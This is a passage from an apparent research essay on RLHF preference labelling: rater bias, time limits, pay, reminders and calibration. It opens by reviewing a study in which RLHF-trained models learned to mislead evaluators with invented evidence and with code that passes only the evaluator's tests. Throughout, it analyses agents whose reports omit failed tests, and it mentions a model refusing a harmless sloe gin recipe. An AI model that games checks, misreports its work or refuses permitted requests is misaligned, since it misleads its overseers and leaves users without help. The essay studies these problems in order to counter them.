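Training on preference labels might also make misjudgment more common over time, by teaching models what raters fail to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers saw the story passage, two possible answers and the model's argument, then decided which answer was right. Ten students with Python experience decided whether the programs were correct, and could run them on their own tests. Both groups worked under time limits and earned more for correct verdicts.

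The table shows how often evaluators approved a wrong answer, before and after the models went through reinforcement learning.

| Task and source of reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

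The models got hardly any better at the tasks. Training made their arguments about the stories more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. It also made their programs harder to read, so evaluators had to depend on a few simple tests of their own. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer judging the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

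In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) question whether this result would arise in ordinary training. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task never received the story. The model being trained received only the beginning, which in roughly 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so the obvious way to earn reward was to become persuasive. When they repeated the training with full stories, a newer model, a general reward model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

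Chandna and colleagues tested only that one setting and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found shortened prompts in the programming task, but to a lesser degree. Wen's team replied that the incomplete information was deliberate, because real evaluators often lack complete information too. The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models mislead people, but capable evaluators who were paid to find the right answer and asked about nothing else still approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers about the stories.

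The flawed setup also resembles a common labeling task. A reward model that scores an argument without the story is much like a rater who reads an agent's report without the test log, because each can reward only what sounds right. Developers who collect labels under those conditions may get a result similar to the one Wen and colleagues got by training on too little information.

### When an admission counts against the answer

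Raters may understand an honest report perfectly well and hold its honesty against it. No published experiment appears to have compared a disclosed flaw with the same flaw left unmentioned, with raters choosing between the two. The logic is simple enough, though. Return to the instructed rater for whom candor is worth 0.6 and polish 0.8, and suppose that a failing test costs a report 1 point. The candid report loses the whole point because the rater knows about the failure. The rater has no log and thinks there is a 30% chance that the glossy report hides a similar problem, so that report loses only 0.3. The candid report's share falls from 45% to

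sigmoid(0.6 − 0.8 − 0.7) = sigmoid(−0.9) ≈ 29%.

The penalty for disclosure, here 0.7, is the weight the rater gives the flaw multiplied by the rater's estimate of the chance that the other answer doesn't share it. The rater would have to give candor a weight of more than 1.5 to overcome this penalty. Showing the rater that both agents left the same test failing removes the penalty and returns the share to 45%. An instruction might remove part of it by telling raters to be suspicious of omissions, for example by treating an unreported test result as a likely failure. If that raised the rater's estimate of the chance that the other answer shares the flaw from 30% to 80%, the share would be about 40%.

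*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* provides the closest human evidence. Crowdworkers flagged factual errors more often in uncertain answers (7.1%) than in answers with no requested style (4.3%), although the paper's own check found fewer. Expressing doubt seems to have made people suspect mistakes that weren't there. However, each style had at most about 300 answers, so the difference comes to only a few answers. General caution is also different from admitting a specific failure. People's default dislike of admitted limits fits the same pattern, but those admissions often replaced an answer.

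Reward models provide cleaner comparisons because researchers can change only the wording of an answer. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer reduced reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models favored responses with a high confidence score attached, although the underlying answers were the same.

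A modest bias against doubt among raters can evidently become a severe one in the reward model. *Relying on the Unreliable* allows a rough comparison. The human labels showed a 9% penalty for doubt, while a reward model trained on the same collection of datasets gave plain openings an average score of 4.03 and doubtful ones −1.86. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that gap would mean choosing the plain opening more than 99% of the time. The exact gap means little because the test used isolated phrases such as "I think it's", which are unusual inputs. Still, an instruction that removed only half of the raters' bias might leave the trained system almost as reluctant to express doubt.

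### When raters reward empty hedging

A firmer instruction can also make labels worse if it leads raters to put more weight on candor but they mistake any expression of doubt for candor. If two equally polished answers made the same correct claim, but one added a needless "it's hard to say for certain", these raters would prefer the hedged answer 55% of the time when candor has a weight of 0.2, and 65% of the time when the instruction triples that weight.

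OpenAI suspected something like this when InstructGPT hedged about the cannonball and the pumpkin. In a more troubling example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and the model replied that there was "no clear answer" and described what "some experts" believe. The hedge made the nonsense sound more scholarly. OpenAI blamed this mistake mainly on a shortage of training prompts with false premises, not on its labelers, but a rater looking for humility could easily have approved the answer. OpenAI also wrote that "more study is needed on the exact effect of different instruction sets", which is still true.

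The same model can be both assertive and evasive. Hosking and colleagues found Llama 2 13B unusually assertive for its quality, but when asked how to make sloe gin, it warned that this might be illegal in some places, mentioned harmful ingredients and gave no recipe. Its system prompt told it to be safe, so its raters may not be responsible for the evasion.

Corrections to reward models can also overshoot. In *One Bias After Another*, the method for removing reward models' bias against uncertainty made them prefer uncertain answers to direct ones in general. But this preference still depended on how uncertain the model really was, and an honesty-first instruction needs to make people's preferences depend on that too.

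### Would trained raters or separate questions solve the problem?

Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and a trained, knowledgeable group of raters could reduce the bias. Developers could also ask about factual accuracy separately, so that raters don't have to weigh it against style in a single verdict.

If raters mark errors and overall quality separately, the developer can decide how much each should count instead of relying on thousands of raters to balance them correctly. But the crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive answers were already answering a separate question about facts. Their mistakes would carry over into the developer's formula, and giving factuality more weight would reward the assertive answers whose errors they had missed.

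The results for better raters are mixed. The authors' own annotations suggest that careful, knowledgeable readers catch far more errors than crowdworkers. But Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators practice examples, checked their skills and paid them for accuracy, and persuasive wrong answers still misled them. Clark and colleagues briefly trained people to tell human from machine text, which changed what they looked at more than how well they judged.

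Feedback can teach people very well which answers to rely on when they can see a cue that separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people played 50 rounds of trivia with an AI whose confident answers were always right and whose doubtful ones were always wrong. After each round, they learned whether they had been right to rely on it. After about 20 rounds, they relied on confident answers 99% of the time and doubtful ones about 1%. Another group saw five confident but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In the later rounds, when the AI's confidence was reliable again, their scores averaged 86%, compared with 98% for people who had seen five doubtful but correct answers. The researchers excluded the weakest fifth of participants, so ordinary raters would probably do less well. Raters who have spent months reading overconfident answers may need more than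 a few corrective examples.

Developers can also ask raters about something easier to judge than whether an answer is true. Crowdworkers agreed much more about whether an answer refused a request than about whether its facts were right. "Does the report say whether every test passed?" is closer to the question about refusal, because a rater can answer it by reading the report. But to write such a question, the developer has to know in advance which facts an agent might leave out.

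## Do time limits and piece-rate pay weaken the instruction?

Even a question that a rater can answer by reading the report takes longer than judging tone. Suppose a rater has the test log for the billing job. To judge which report is more honest, they have to open the log, find the refund test, and check what each report says about it. That could take several minutes, while they can tell which report sounds more professional in a few seconds. Anything that penalizes raters for taking longer should therefore push them toward judging tone, whatever the guideline says.

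Under piece-rate pay, meaning payment per completed judgment, raters earn less per hour when they take longer on each one. At an invented rate of $1 per comparison, a rater who spends three minutes on each earns $20 an hour, and one who spends nine minutes earns $6.67. The careful rater could have done two more quick comparisons in the extra six minutes, so each proper check costs them $2. Raising the rate increases this loss. At $3 per comparison, the careful rater earns $20 an hour and the hurried one earns $60, so a proper check costs $6.

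Raters paid by the hour don't lose money by spending longer on a check, unless the employer also expects a certain number of judgments per hour. A time limit can restrict checking more than either kind of pay, because a rater with five minutes can't finish a nine-minute check even if they are willing to lose money on it.

### Lower accuracy or a smaller effect?

Rushing could make labels worse without making the instruction less effective. For the hypothetical raters, polish adds 0.8 to the glossy report's appeal, and the instruction raises the weight on candor from 0.2 to 0.6. The table shows three possible effects of rushing on these raters. Polish might count for more, say 1.0, in both groups. Half of the raters might stop checking which report is candid, so that only polish affects their choice and they pick the candid report 31% of the time with or without the instruction. Or raters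 might click at random on 30% of the pairs.

| | No instruction | Instructed | Instruction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hurry | 35% | 45% | 10 points |
| Polish counts for more | 31% | 40% | 9 points |
| Half of raters stop checking | 33% | 38% | 5 points |
| 30% of clicks are random | 40% | 47% | 7 points |

Among the instructed raters alone, the decline is much the same in the second and third rows, although the instruction's effect is nearly unchanged in one and halved in the other. Looking only at these raters would be even more misleading with random clicking, because the candid report's share rises while the instruction's effect shrinks.

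To tell these cases apart, a study has to vary both the instruction and the time or pay, which takes four groups. About 370 independent labels per group would probably be enough to detect the ten-point effect, but detecting a drop from ten points to five would take about 3,200 in each of the four groups. Most research on time and pay measures only how accurate people are, so it can show whether hurry harms judgment in general but not whether it weakens an instruction.

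### How long raters take

Three minutes per comparison is realistic. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) paid 16 screened raters $16 an hour to compare answers from language models. The raters took about 180 seconds per comparison, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds, so a nine-minute check would be more than four standard deviations above the average. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), hired raters took about 150 seconds per evaluation, and the researchers took almost the same time.

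Raters' speed can vary a lot within one project. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of short stories on six qualities. The typical time per pair was 108 seconds for the fastest person and 418 for the slowest. At $1 per pair, the fastest would have earned about $33 an hour and the slowest less than $9. Removing the fastest person's ratings changed the results no more than removing those of some much slower people, so the slower raters were not obviously doing better work.

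Other evidence suggests that speed is a poor measure of care. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, the evaluations with the largest disagreements often included a rater who had given several answers the same score after a very brief look, but they also included raters who had taken more than 1,000 seconds, perhaps because they had lost concentration. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) studied three people who labeled the sentiment of tweets. In later batches they worked faster and agreed less, but speed did not explain the loss of agreement. The paper attributes both changes to fading engagement, and two of the three had begun to give the same label many times in a row. If fading engagement is the cause, removing a time limit may not help much.

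### What raters read

Eye tracking shows more directly what people might miss when they read. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025, *OASST-ETC Dataset*) tracked the eyes of 24 people in a laboratory as they rated pairs of answers and chose the better one. The answers averaged only 58 words, and every participant had at least a master's degree, yet their eyes never paused on about half of the words. People often skip short or predictable words when they read, so the participants didn't necessarily miss half of the content. But a failure report can depend on one short word, such as the "not" in "does not pass".

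In a larger study, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recruited 300 online raters to judge 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The text was blurry until raters moved the mouse over it, which let the researchers record what they read. Raters rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer but skipped more toward the end. They also skipped more of the answer they rejected than of the one they chose, probably because they had already made up their minds.

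These habits could affect how raters judge the billing reports. If the candid report mentions the failed refund test in its last sentence, some raters will never see it. The glossy report is even harder to judge, because a rater has to read all of it to be sure that it omits the failure. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer, which would give raters less reason to skip it.

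The raters earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs of answers however long they took, so reading less raised their hourly pay. But the study had no group with hourly pay, and people may skip the ends of answers under any scheme. Skipping also didn't clearly reduce agreement. Raters who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as raters who disagreed, and those who disagreed had read slightly more slowly. Difficult choices probably take longer and produce more disagreement, which is one reason simply comparing fast and slow raters can't show what a time limit would do.

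### When the same rater gives different answers

Repeating an item can reveal weak or careless judgments that timing the rater would not. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. In about 20% of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100.

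The researchers examined 44 cases in which identical text received scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 involved content that gave people no basis for a preference, such as the greeting. Another 14 involved content that people could reasonably judge differently, and four suggested confusion about the task. In one of those four, the model only repeated the user's prompt, and the rater scored it 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, presumably without reading it carefully the second time.

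Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't fully explain the rest of the inconsistency, because raters who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. They didn't vary time limits or pay, so their results don't show how much of the inconsistency comes from rushing.

PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, gives reason to worry that careless errors skew in one direction. The less consistent half of its raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. If hurried raters similarly favor polished responses, collecting more of their labels will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the bias toward polish.

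### Experiments with time limits

The best-known experiments on time limits found that they can help. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked online workers to rate documents' relevance to a search topic on a four-level scale, and compared their ratings with those of experts. Workers without a time limit took a median of about 13 seconds per document, and judgments that took roughly 5 to 25 seconds agreed best with the experts.

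In a second experiment, the document disappeared after 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds, but workers could still answer afterward. The table shows their agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, as reported in Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*.

| Time limit | Workers in the United States | Workers in India |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 15 seconds | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 7 seconds | 0.51 | 0.36 |
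| 3 seconds | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Everyone started with the 30-second documents and finished with the 3-second ones, so practice may have made the shorter limits look better than they were. A third experiment avoided this by giving each worker the same limit throughout, and it reused the documents from the untimed experiment. With a 15-second limit, agreement was 0.49 in the United States and 0.50 in India, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 without a limit. The 15-second limit therefore barely changed agreement, though it produced slightly better results than a 30-second limit.

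In the final experiment, workers had to keep the document open for a fixed time before they could answer. Agreement was best at 25 to 30 seconds. The rule prevents both rushing and dawdling, so it is partly a minimum time. A developer who pays raters by the piece could use the same rule, because a rater who has to wait three minutes gains nothing by deciding in ten seconds. However, raters might spend the wait on something else.

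*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between raters, cites evidence that strict viewing limits reduce performance and satisfaction. It also warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

The effect of a time limit probably depends on how quickly a worker can find the relevant evidence. A worker with 15 seconds can judge a document's relevance fairly well, because a skim often reveals what it is about, but skimming won't show whether "I'm about 60% sure" is a warranted hedge. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to check difficult answers under time limits and often approved wrong ones, but the study had no group without a limit.

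### When more pay buys better work

In two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, Mason and Watts found in 2009 that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than people who earned less. But a quota scheme, which pays for completing a set amount of work, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

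Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found a more encouraging result on the same marketplace. They paid a base of 50 cents for each of four tasks and offered some workers another $1 for doing the task well. They also checked whether workers who weren't offered the bonus did better work when they took longer.

| Task | Did longer work go with better work? | Did the bonus improve quality? |
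|---|---|---|
| Find 20 spelling errors in an article | Yes, 0.42 more errors found per minute | Yes, 1.3 more errors found |
| Spot differences between pictures | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Yes |
| Copy out handwriting | No | No clear improvement |
| Transcribe heavily accented speech | No | No |

The bonus helped only with tasks where more effort seemed to improve accuracy. People copying handwriting already got about 95% of the words right without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. People transcribing speech got only about 75% right, but they apparently couldn't understand the remaining words however hard they tried.

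Judging the billing reports could resemble either proofreading or transcription, depending on whether the rater has the test log. A rater with the log can find the failed test by looking for it, so paying for accuracy should help. Without the log, neither better pay nor more time will help the rater notice that a report omits the failed test. Piece-rate pay should therefore weaken an honesty-first instruction mainly when raters have evidence they could check. Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot at a fixed rate of pay to see whether people who take longer do better. A developer could run one on pairs where the right choice is known.

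An unconditional extra $1 improved proofreading as much as the bonus did, which seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues think people worked harder because they feared losing the larger payment if the buyer rejected their work. Among people with no bonus, those who knew that finding a single error would guarantee their pay found 1.5 fewer errors than those without the guarantee. Piece-rate pay therefore doesn't reward speed alone if the buyer might refuse careless work. The bonus still cost less than paying everyone more, with total pay averaging 97 cents per person instead of $1.50.

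To reward accurate preference labels, a developer needs to know which choices are right. Ho and colleagues judged proofreaders partly by the errors that other workers had found, but this approach could backfire when raters are judging honesty. If most raters choose the glossy report, a bonus for agreeing with the majority pays people to choose it too. The developer would instead have to score raters on pairs where it already knows about the failed test.

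Such a bonus might have to be large. At $20 an hour, six extra minutes of checking cost a rater $2. Suppose checking raises the chance of a correct choice from 50% to 100%, and the developer scores one comparison in ten without telling raters which. Checking then raises the chance of a bonus by only five percentage points per comparison, so the bonus has to be at least $40 to make up for the lost time. If the developer scored every comparison, $4 would be enough, but the developer would then have to know the right answer to every pair and would have little need for raters.

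### Varying the instructions and the pay together

In the experiment closest to the four-group design, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023, *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*) showed 307 online workers photographs of 100 building entrances and asked whether each entrance was free of barriers for a person in a wheelchair. They randomly gave each worker one of three sets of instructions. One group of 101 received a general standard, that wheelchair users must be able to enter without help from another person. Another 104 received full rules, which said that entrances must have no steps, that a doorstep of up to two centimeters was acceptable, and that ramps must have a handrail. The remaining 102 received the rules without some details, such as the handrail.

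About half of the people in the study could earn a £3 bonus on top of a £4.50 base payment. The researchers picked ten of each person's answers at random and paid the bonus if at least eight were correct.

Better instructions improved accuracy much more than the bonus did. Accuracy was 85.6% with the full rules, 76.8% with the incomplete rules and 74.9% with the general standard. People who could earn the bonus were 80.1% accurate, compared with 78.2% for those who couldn't. The group with both the full rules and the bonus was the most accurate, at 86.7%.

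The full rules also improved accuracy with less extra time and money than the bonus, leaving aside the cost of writing them. People who had the full rules took 2.95 seconds per image, 15% longer than people with the general standard. The bonus made people 27% slower, for a much smaller gain in accuracy, and could add two-thirds to their pay. It may have been a weak incentive because it was fairly easy to win. Someone who got 75% of the images right would have had about a 53% chance of earning it, compared with about 82% for someone who got 85% right.

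In the study by Laux and colleagues, a bonus appears to have made people slightly more accurate while barely changing the effect of the instruction. If the groups with and without the bonus were equal in size, the published averages imply that the full rules raised accuracy over the general standard by about 10 points without the bonus and about 11 points with it. Laux and colleagues report that the bonus had a significant effect only for people with the full rules. This doesn't show that pay and precise instructions reinforce each other, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without differing between them.

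Time may have mattered more than pay. People who spent longer on each image were more accurate, but only if they had the full rules. We would expect this if checking helps more when instructions are detailed, and it suggests that a tight time limit would reduce accuracy most for people with detailed instructions. However, people chose their own pace, and conscientious workers may take longer and read the rules more carefully. The researchers would have had to assign time limits at random to separate these explanations.

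The study also differs from preference labeling in ways that probably make instructions look more effective. The researchers used the full rules to decide which answers were correct, so people given the general standard could lose points for accepting a ramp without a handrail, a requirement nobody had told them about. An honesty-first instruction seldom supplies such a simple missing fact. The evidence was also visible in the photograph, and people needed only about three seconds to judge it. Nobody had a reason to prefer the wrong answer, whereas a rater might prefer the glossy report.

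We don't know how much time limits or piece-rate pay would weaken an honesty-first instruction, because nobody appears to have published even the simpler randomized test of such an instruction on text answers. Laux and colleagues' result gives some reason to think that a good instruction can work despite ordinary differences in pay, at least when following it takes only seconds. Their participants also had the instructions on the screen beside every image, an advantage many raters lack.

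## Do reminders and refresher calibration sessions keep raters on the instruction?

Unlike the workers who judged building entrances, Anthropic's raters had to open a separate page to find the firmest warnings about invented facts. How noticeable an instruction is at the moment of choice, or its salience, could matter even to raters who agree with it. A rater who read on Monday that the answer disclosing a failure should win may be thinking mostly about tone by the two-hundredth comparison on Friday.

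Developers can cheaply remind raters of the rule by printing it beside the question or repeating it now and then. A calibration session, in which raters judge pre-scored examples and compare their verdicts with the intended ones, takes hours of paid time. A reminder may be enough for a rater who understands the rule but has stopped thinking about it. A rater who mistakes every "maybe" for honesty needs a calibration session to see their errors, because a reminder would only make them favor "maybe" more often.

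### A notice beside each item

Content moderation research has tested notices that workers see while they judge. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that in two widely used datasets, raters were more likely to mark tweets as offensive or abusive if the wording suggested African American English (AAE). A classifier trained on one of these datasets wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

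The researchers then asked online workers whether each of 1,351 tweets was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third group's instructions encouraged them to consider the author's likely race directly. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

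| What workers saw | Could offend anyone | Offensive to me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect notice | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and race notice | 30.1% | 18.0% |

With "maybe" counted as half a yes, every drop from the first row is statistically significant except the smallest, from 26.9% to 23.2%. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that part of the bias comes from the labeling rather than the tweets. That seems right, since all three groups judged the same tweets.

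An honesty reminder might have a smaller effect. The notices gave workers information about the author that they may not have had, whereas "remember to put honesty first" adds no information about either answer. Sap and colleagues also point out that people may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Raters probably feel less of that pressure when they choose a polished report.

The published averages also combine all the AAE tweets, some of which were presumably offensive by any standard. The notices may have made workers more lenient toward those as well, so we can't tell whether workers became better at recognizing harmless AAE or just less willing to call any AAE tweet offensive. A test of an honesty reminder would have the same problem if it included only warranted hedges.

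Raters' existing beliefs may limit a notice's effect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English (AAE) as racist, while raters' race made no detectable difference. The paper suggests recruiting people who speak AAE or understand that its typical words are not inherently toxic, or priming raters with that knowledge. A developer could similarly recruit raters who already value a frank admission of failure, though they might also rate empty hedges too highly.

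### Warnings about bias and prompts about accuracy

A reminder can also concern the rater's own opinions. *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, proposed measuring bias by comparing workers' opinions on a topic with their labels for statements about it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019), the same researchers tried to reduce the bias, including by warning workers about it. Workers with strong opinions produced biased labels, according to *Demographic Biases of Crowd Workers in Key Opinion Leaders Finding* (2021), which calls the attempt to reduce the bias promising but gives no effect size. Raters may find such a warning harder to use when the bias is a preference for confident prose. People generally know where they stand on a political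 issue, but they may not realize that tone is affecting their choice.

Researchers have tested reminders about accuracy much more extensively, mostly with people deciding whether to share news online. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues asked some participants to judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline before they saw headlines about COVID-19. The gap between participants' willingness to share true and false headlines was nearly three times as large with this prompt as without it.

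A replication found a much weaker effect. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) detected no effect among the first 701 participants. After the team expanded the sample to 1,583, the effect was statistically significant but small. The gap between true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt and 0.10 without it. Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined 20 of their own team's experiments, with 26,863 participants, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*. The prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by about 10% relative to the control groups.

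If raters choose the glossy billing report 58% of the time, a reminder that produces a 10% relative reduction would lower that only to about 52%, so they would still choose it slightly more often than the candid report. A researcher would need roughly 1,100 independent labels per group to detect this six-point change reliably.

The effect on raters could be smaller still. Accuracy prompts are supposed to work because people scrolling through news care about truth but are thinking about something else, such as what their friends will enjoy. Raters have already been told to judge quality, so they may be less distracted and a reminder may help less. But Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' participants said they valued accuracy and still mostly chose answers they knew to be false, and reminders are meant to close that kind of gap between values and choices.

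### Checking for errors before choosing

A question that raters have to answer is harder to ignore than a printed reminder. An appendix to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* compares two groups who gave overall scores from 1 to 5 to the same set of answers. One group first checked each answer for a list of errors, while the other never saw the list. For almost every kind of error, the first group's overall scores were more closely related to the errors. The paper attributes this to priming, in which an earlier task or experience influences a later judgment.

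Another possible explanation is that the people who checked for errors supplied both the error marks and the scores, whereas the other group's scores came from people who hadn't marked any errors. If someone disliked an answer and marked an error that wasn't there, their dislike would affect both the mark and the score, and the two would be related even if the checklist had no influence. Comparing both groups' scores with errors that a third group found would help to separate these explanations.

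The average scores suggest that any effect on the overall verdict was modest. Among people who hadn't checked for errors, answers from the model Falcon 40B scored slightly higher than those from MPT 30B (3.79 and 3.76). Among people who had checked, Falcon's answers scored lower than MPT's (3.66 and 3.77). The reversal makes sense, because the checkers found more irrelevant material and more misstatements of the prompt in Falcon's answers. But the score for Command 6B's answers hardly changed (3.49 and 3.52), even though they had the second-highest rate of factual errors among the five sources of text.

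A checklist also can't correct for errors that raters fail to notice, such as those in assertive answers.

### What raters believe about the agent

A developer can also prime raters by showing them how the agent behaves. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car and asked them to choose one from each pair. Both videos showed legal driving on the same route, but the car drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Driving faster makes sense for a skilled driver but is dangerous for a poor one, so the better choice depends on how capable the viewer thinks the car is.

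Before judging 15 pairs, a randomly assigned third of the participants watched a video of the car driving well, another third watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest watched no video. Those who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who saw good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that a randomly chosen person from the crash group would favor caution more than a randomly chosen person from the good-driving group about two times in three, ignoring ties.

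Neither video made a statistically significant difference compared with no video, which is the comparison a developer needs when deciding whether to add one. The researchers analyzed only 138 of the 259 participants, 46 per group, and only the choices those participants were extremely confident about. They excluded people who failed attention checks, then randomly removed eight others to make the groups equal in size. Most of this filtering happened after people had seen the videos, so the remaining groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent.

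The equivalent for the billing reports would be to show raters some of the agent's earlier reports alongside the test logs. Raters who learned that the agent often omits failures would have good reason to distrust a report without test results, even if nobody mentioned honesty.

The examples have to be representative, though. A developer who showed only the agent's worst omissions would make raters suspicious of complete reports too. Dandekar and colleagues call this manipulation and recommend sampling examples from the agent's current behavior. Their simulations also give a practical reason to do so. In three of four settings, training worked best when the simulated labeler had an accurate belief about how error-prone the agent was. In the fourth, where the agent made few errors, training worked best when the labeler was overly optimistic.

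The researchers also suggest repeating the demonstrations as the agent improves, so that raters' beliefs about it stay current. They tested only one video, shown before labeling began, so we don't know how long the effect lasts or whether repetition would strengthen it.

### A few different words

The wording of a reminder may also matter. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, 15 people rated how harmful it would be to answer two pairs of requests, each pair expressing the same meaning in different words. On a 100-point scale, average ratings differed by 17.7 points between the two wordings, and the difference was statistically significant for one of the two pairs.

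These results are hard to reconcile with another figure from the same survey. The reported spread implies that the average rating for one pair moved by about 26 points or more, yet only about 13% of participants, or two people, gave ratings at least 15 points apart on either pair. Even if those two people's ratings had moved across the whole scale, everyone else's would have had to move by 14 or 15 points in the same direction to shift the average that much. The survey is also too small to provide strong evidence.

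Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of PluriHarms is more informative because about 90 people rated each pair. Two requests for instructions on dangerously manipulating a nuclear reactor received average harm scores of 79.6 and 64.7. The first included the phrase "ignoring alarms" and the second included "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Two equivalent questions about finding weaknesses in software received almost the same average scores (48.2 and 49.3), but 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart.

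The software questions show that many people can give inconsistent ratings without the wording shifting the group's average. A developer choosing between two reminders should therefore compare the groups' average choices rather than count how many raters changed their minds. These studies varied the requests people judged, not the instructions they followed, so we can't learn from them which wording would make a good honesty reminder.

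### How a calibration session works

Exam boards have used calibration for decades to get many people to score essays by the same standard. A version for preference labels might go like this:

1. Several experts separately judge a set of example pairs. They keep a pair only if they agree on the verdict, and they write down the reason for it.
2. Raters judge the examples on their own, before they see anyone else's choices.
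3. Each rater compares their choices with the experts' verdicts.
4. The group discusses the mismatches, with the evidence in front of them. For the billing reports, they would open the test log and find the failed refund test.
5. Raters judge a new set of pairs, and those who reach a pass mark go on to the real work.

The second step matters because people who hear a confident colleague's verdict first may adopt it. The fifth step needs new pairs because raters can remember the answers to the old ones without understanding the rule.

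The examples for an honesty-first instruction must include both warranted and empty hedges. If all 20 pairs in the final test contain a warranted hedge, a rater who always picks the hedged answer gets a perfect score. If ten pairs contain a warranted hedge and ten an empty one, that rater gets only ten right, as does a rater who always picks the plain answer. The set should also include true admissions of failure and false ones, such as an agent reporting a failed test when every test passed. Raters also need to see the evidence behind each verdict.

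A short test distinguishes weaker raters from stronger ones only roughly. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, a rater who would judge 75% of such pairs correctly in the long run has about a 41% chance of passing, and one who would judge 85% correctly has an 83% chance. If raters can take a second test after failing the first, the weaker rater's chance rises to about 66%. With 80 pairs and the same 80% pass mark, the weaker rater would pass on the first attempt about 18% of the time, and the stronger one more than 90%. A longer test costs more, but a developer can spread it over several days by mixing the pairs into ordinary work.

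### Evidence from job appraisals

Organizational psychologists have studied a similar procedure, called frame-of-reference training, for managers who rate employees. Raters learn what each aspect of performance means and see examples of good, average and poor work. They then practice rating and get feedback on how their ratings compare with experts' ratings.

*Rater Training for Performance Appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviewed experiments on several kinds of rater training and found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy the most, by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. An updated review, *Rater Training Revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), put the improvement at 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and about 69% by the second.

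Even the lower figure is a substantial gain for a training session. But the experiments typically measured accuracy by how close people came to experts' ratings, and the training had just taught one group how the experts rate. The building-entrance study had the same problem. These results are good evidence that practice can transmit a standard, but not that the standard is right.

Honesty guidelines could run into a problem found with another kind of training. Rater error training teaches people to avoid suspicious patterns, such as giving everyone high marks or giving one person the same mark for everything. In *Effects of Rater Training* (1980), Bernardin and Pence found that it reduced those patterns but also made ratings less accurate, because people had replaced one habit with another. Some employees do deserve high marks, and a rater who has learned to avoid giving them will rate those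 employees too low.

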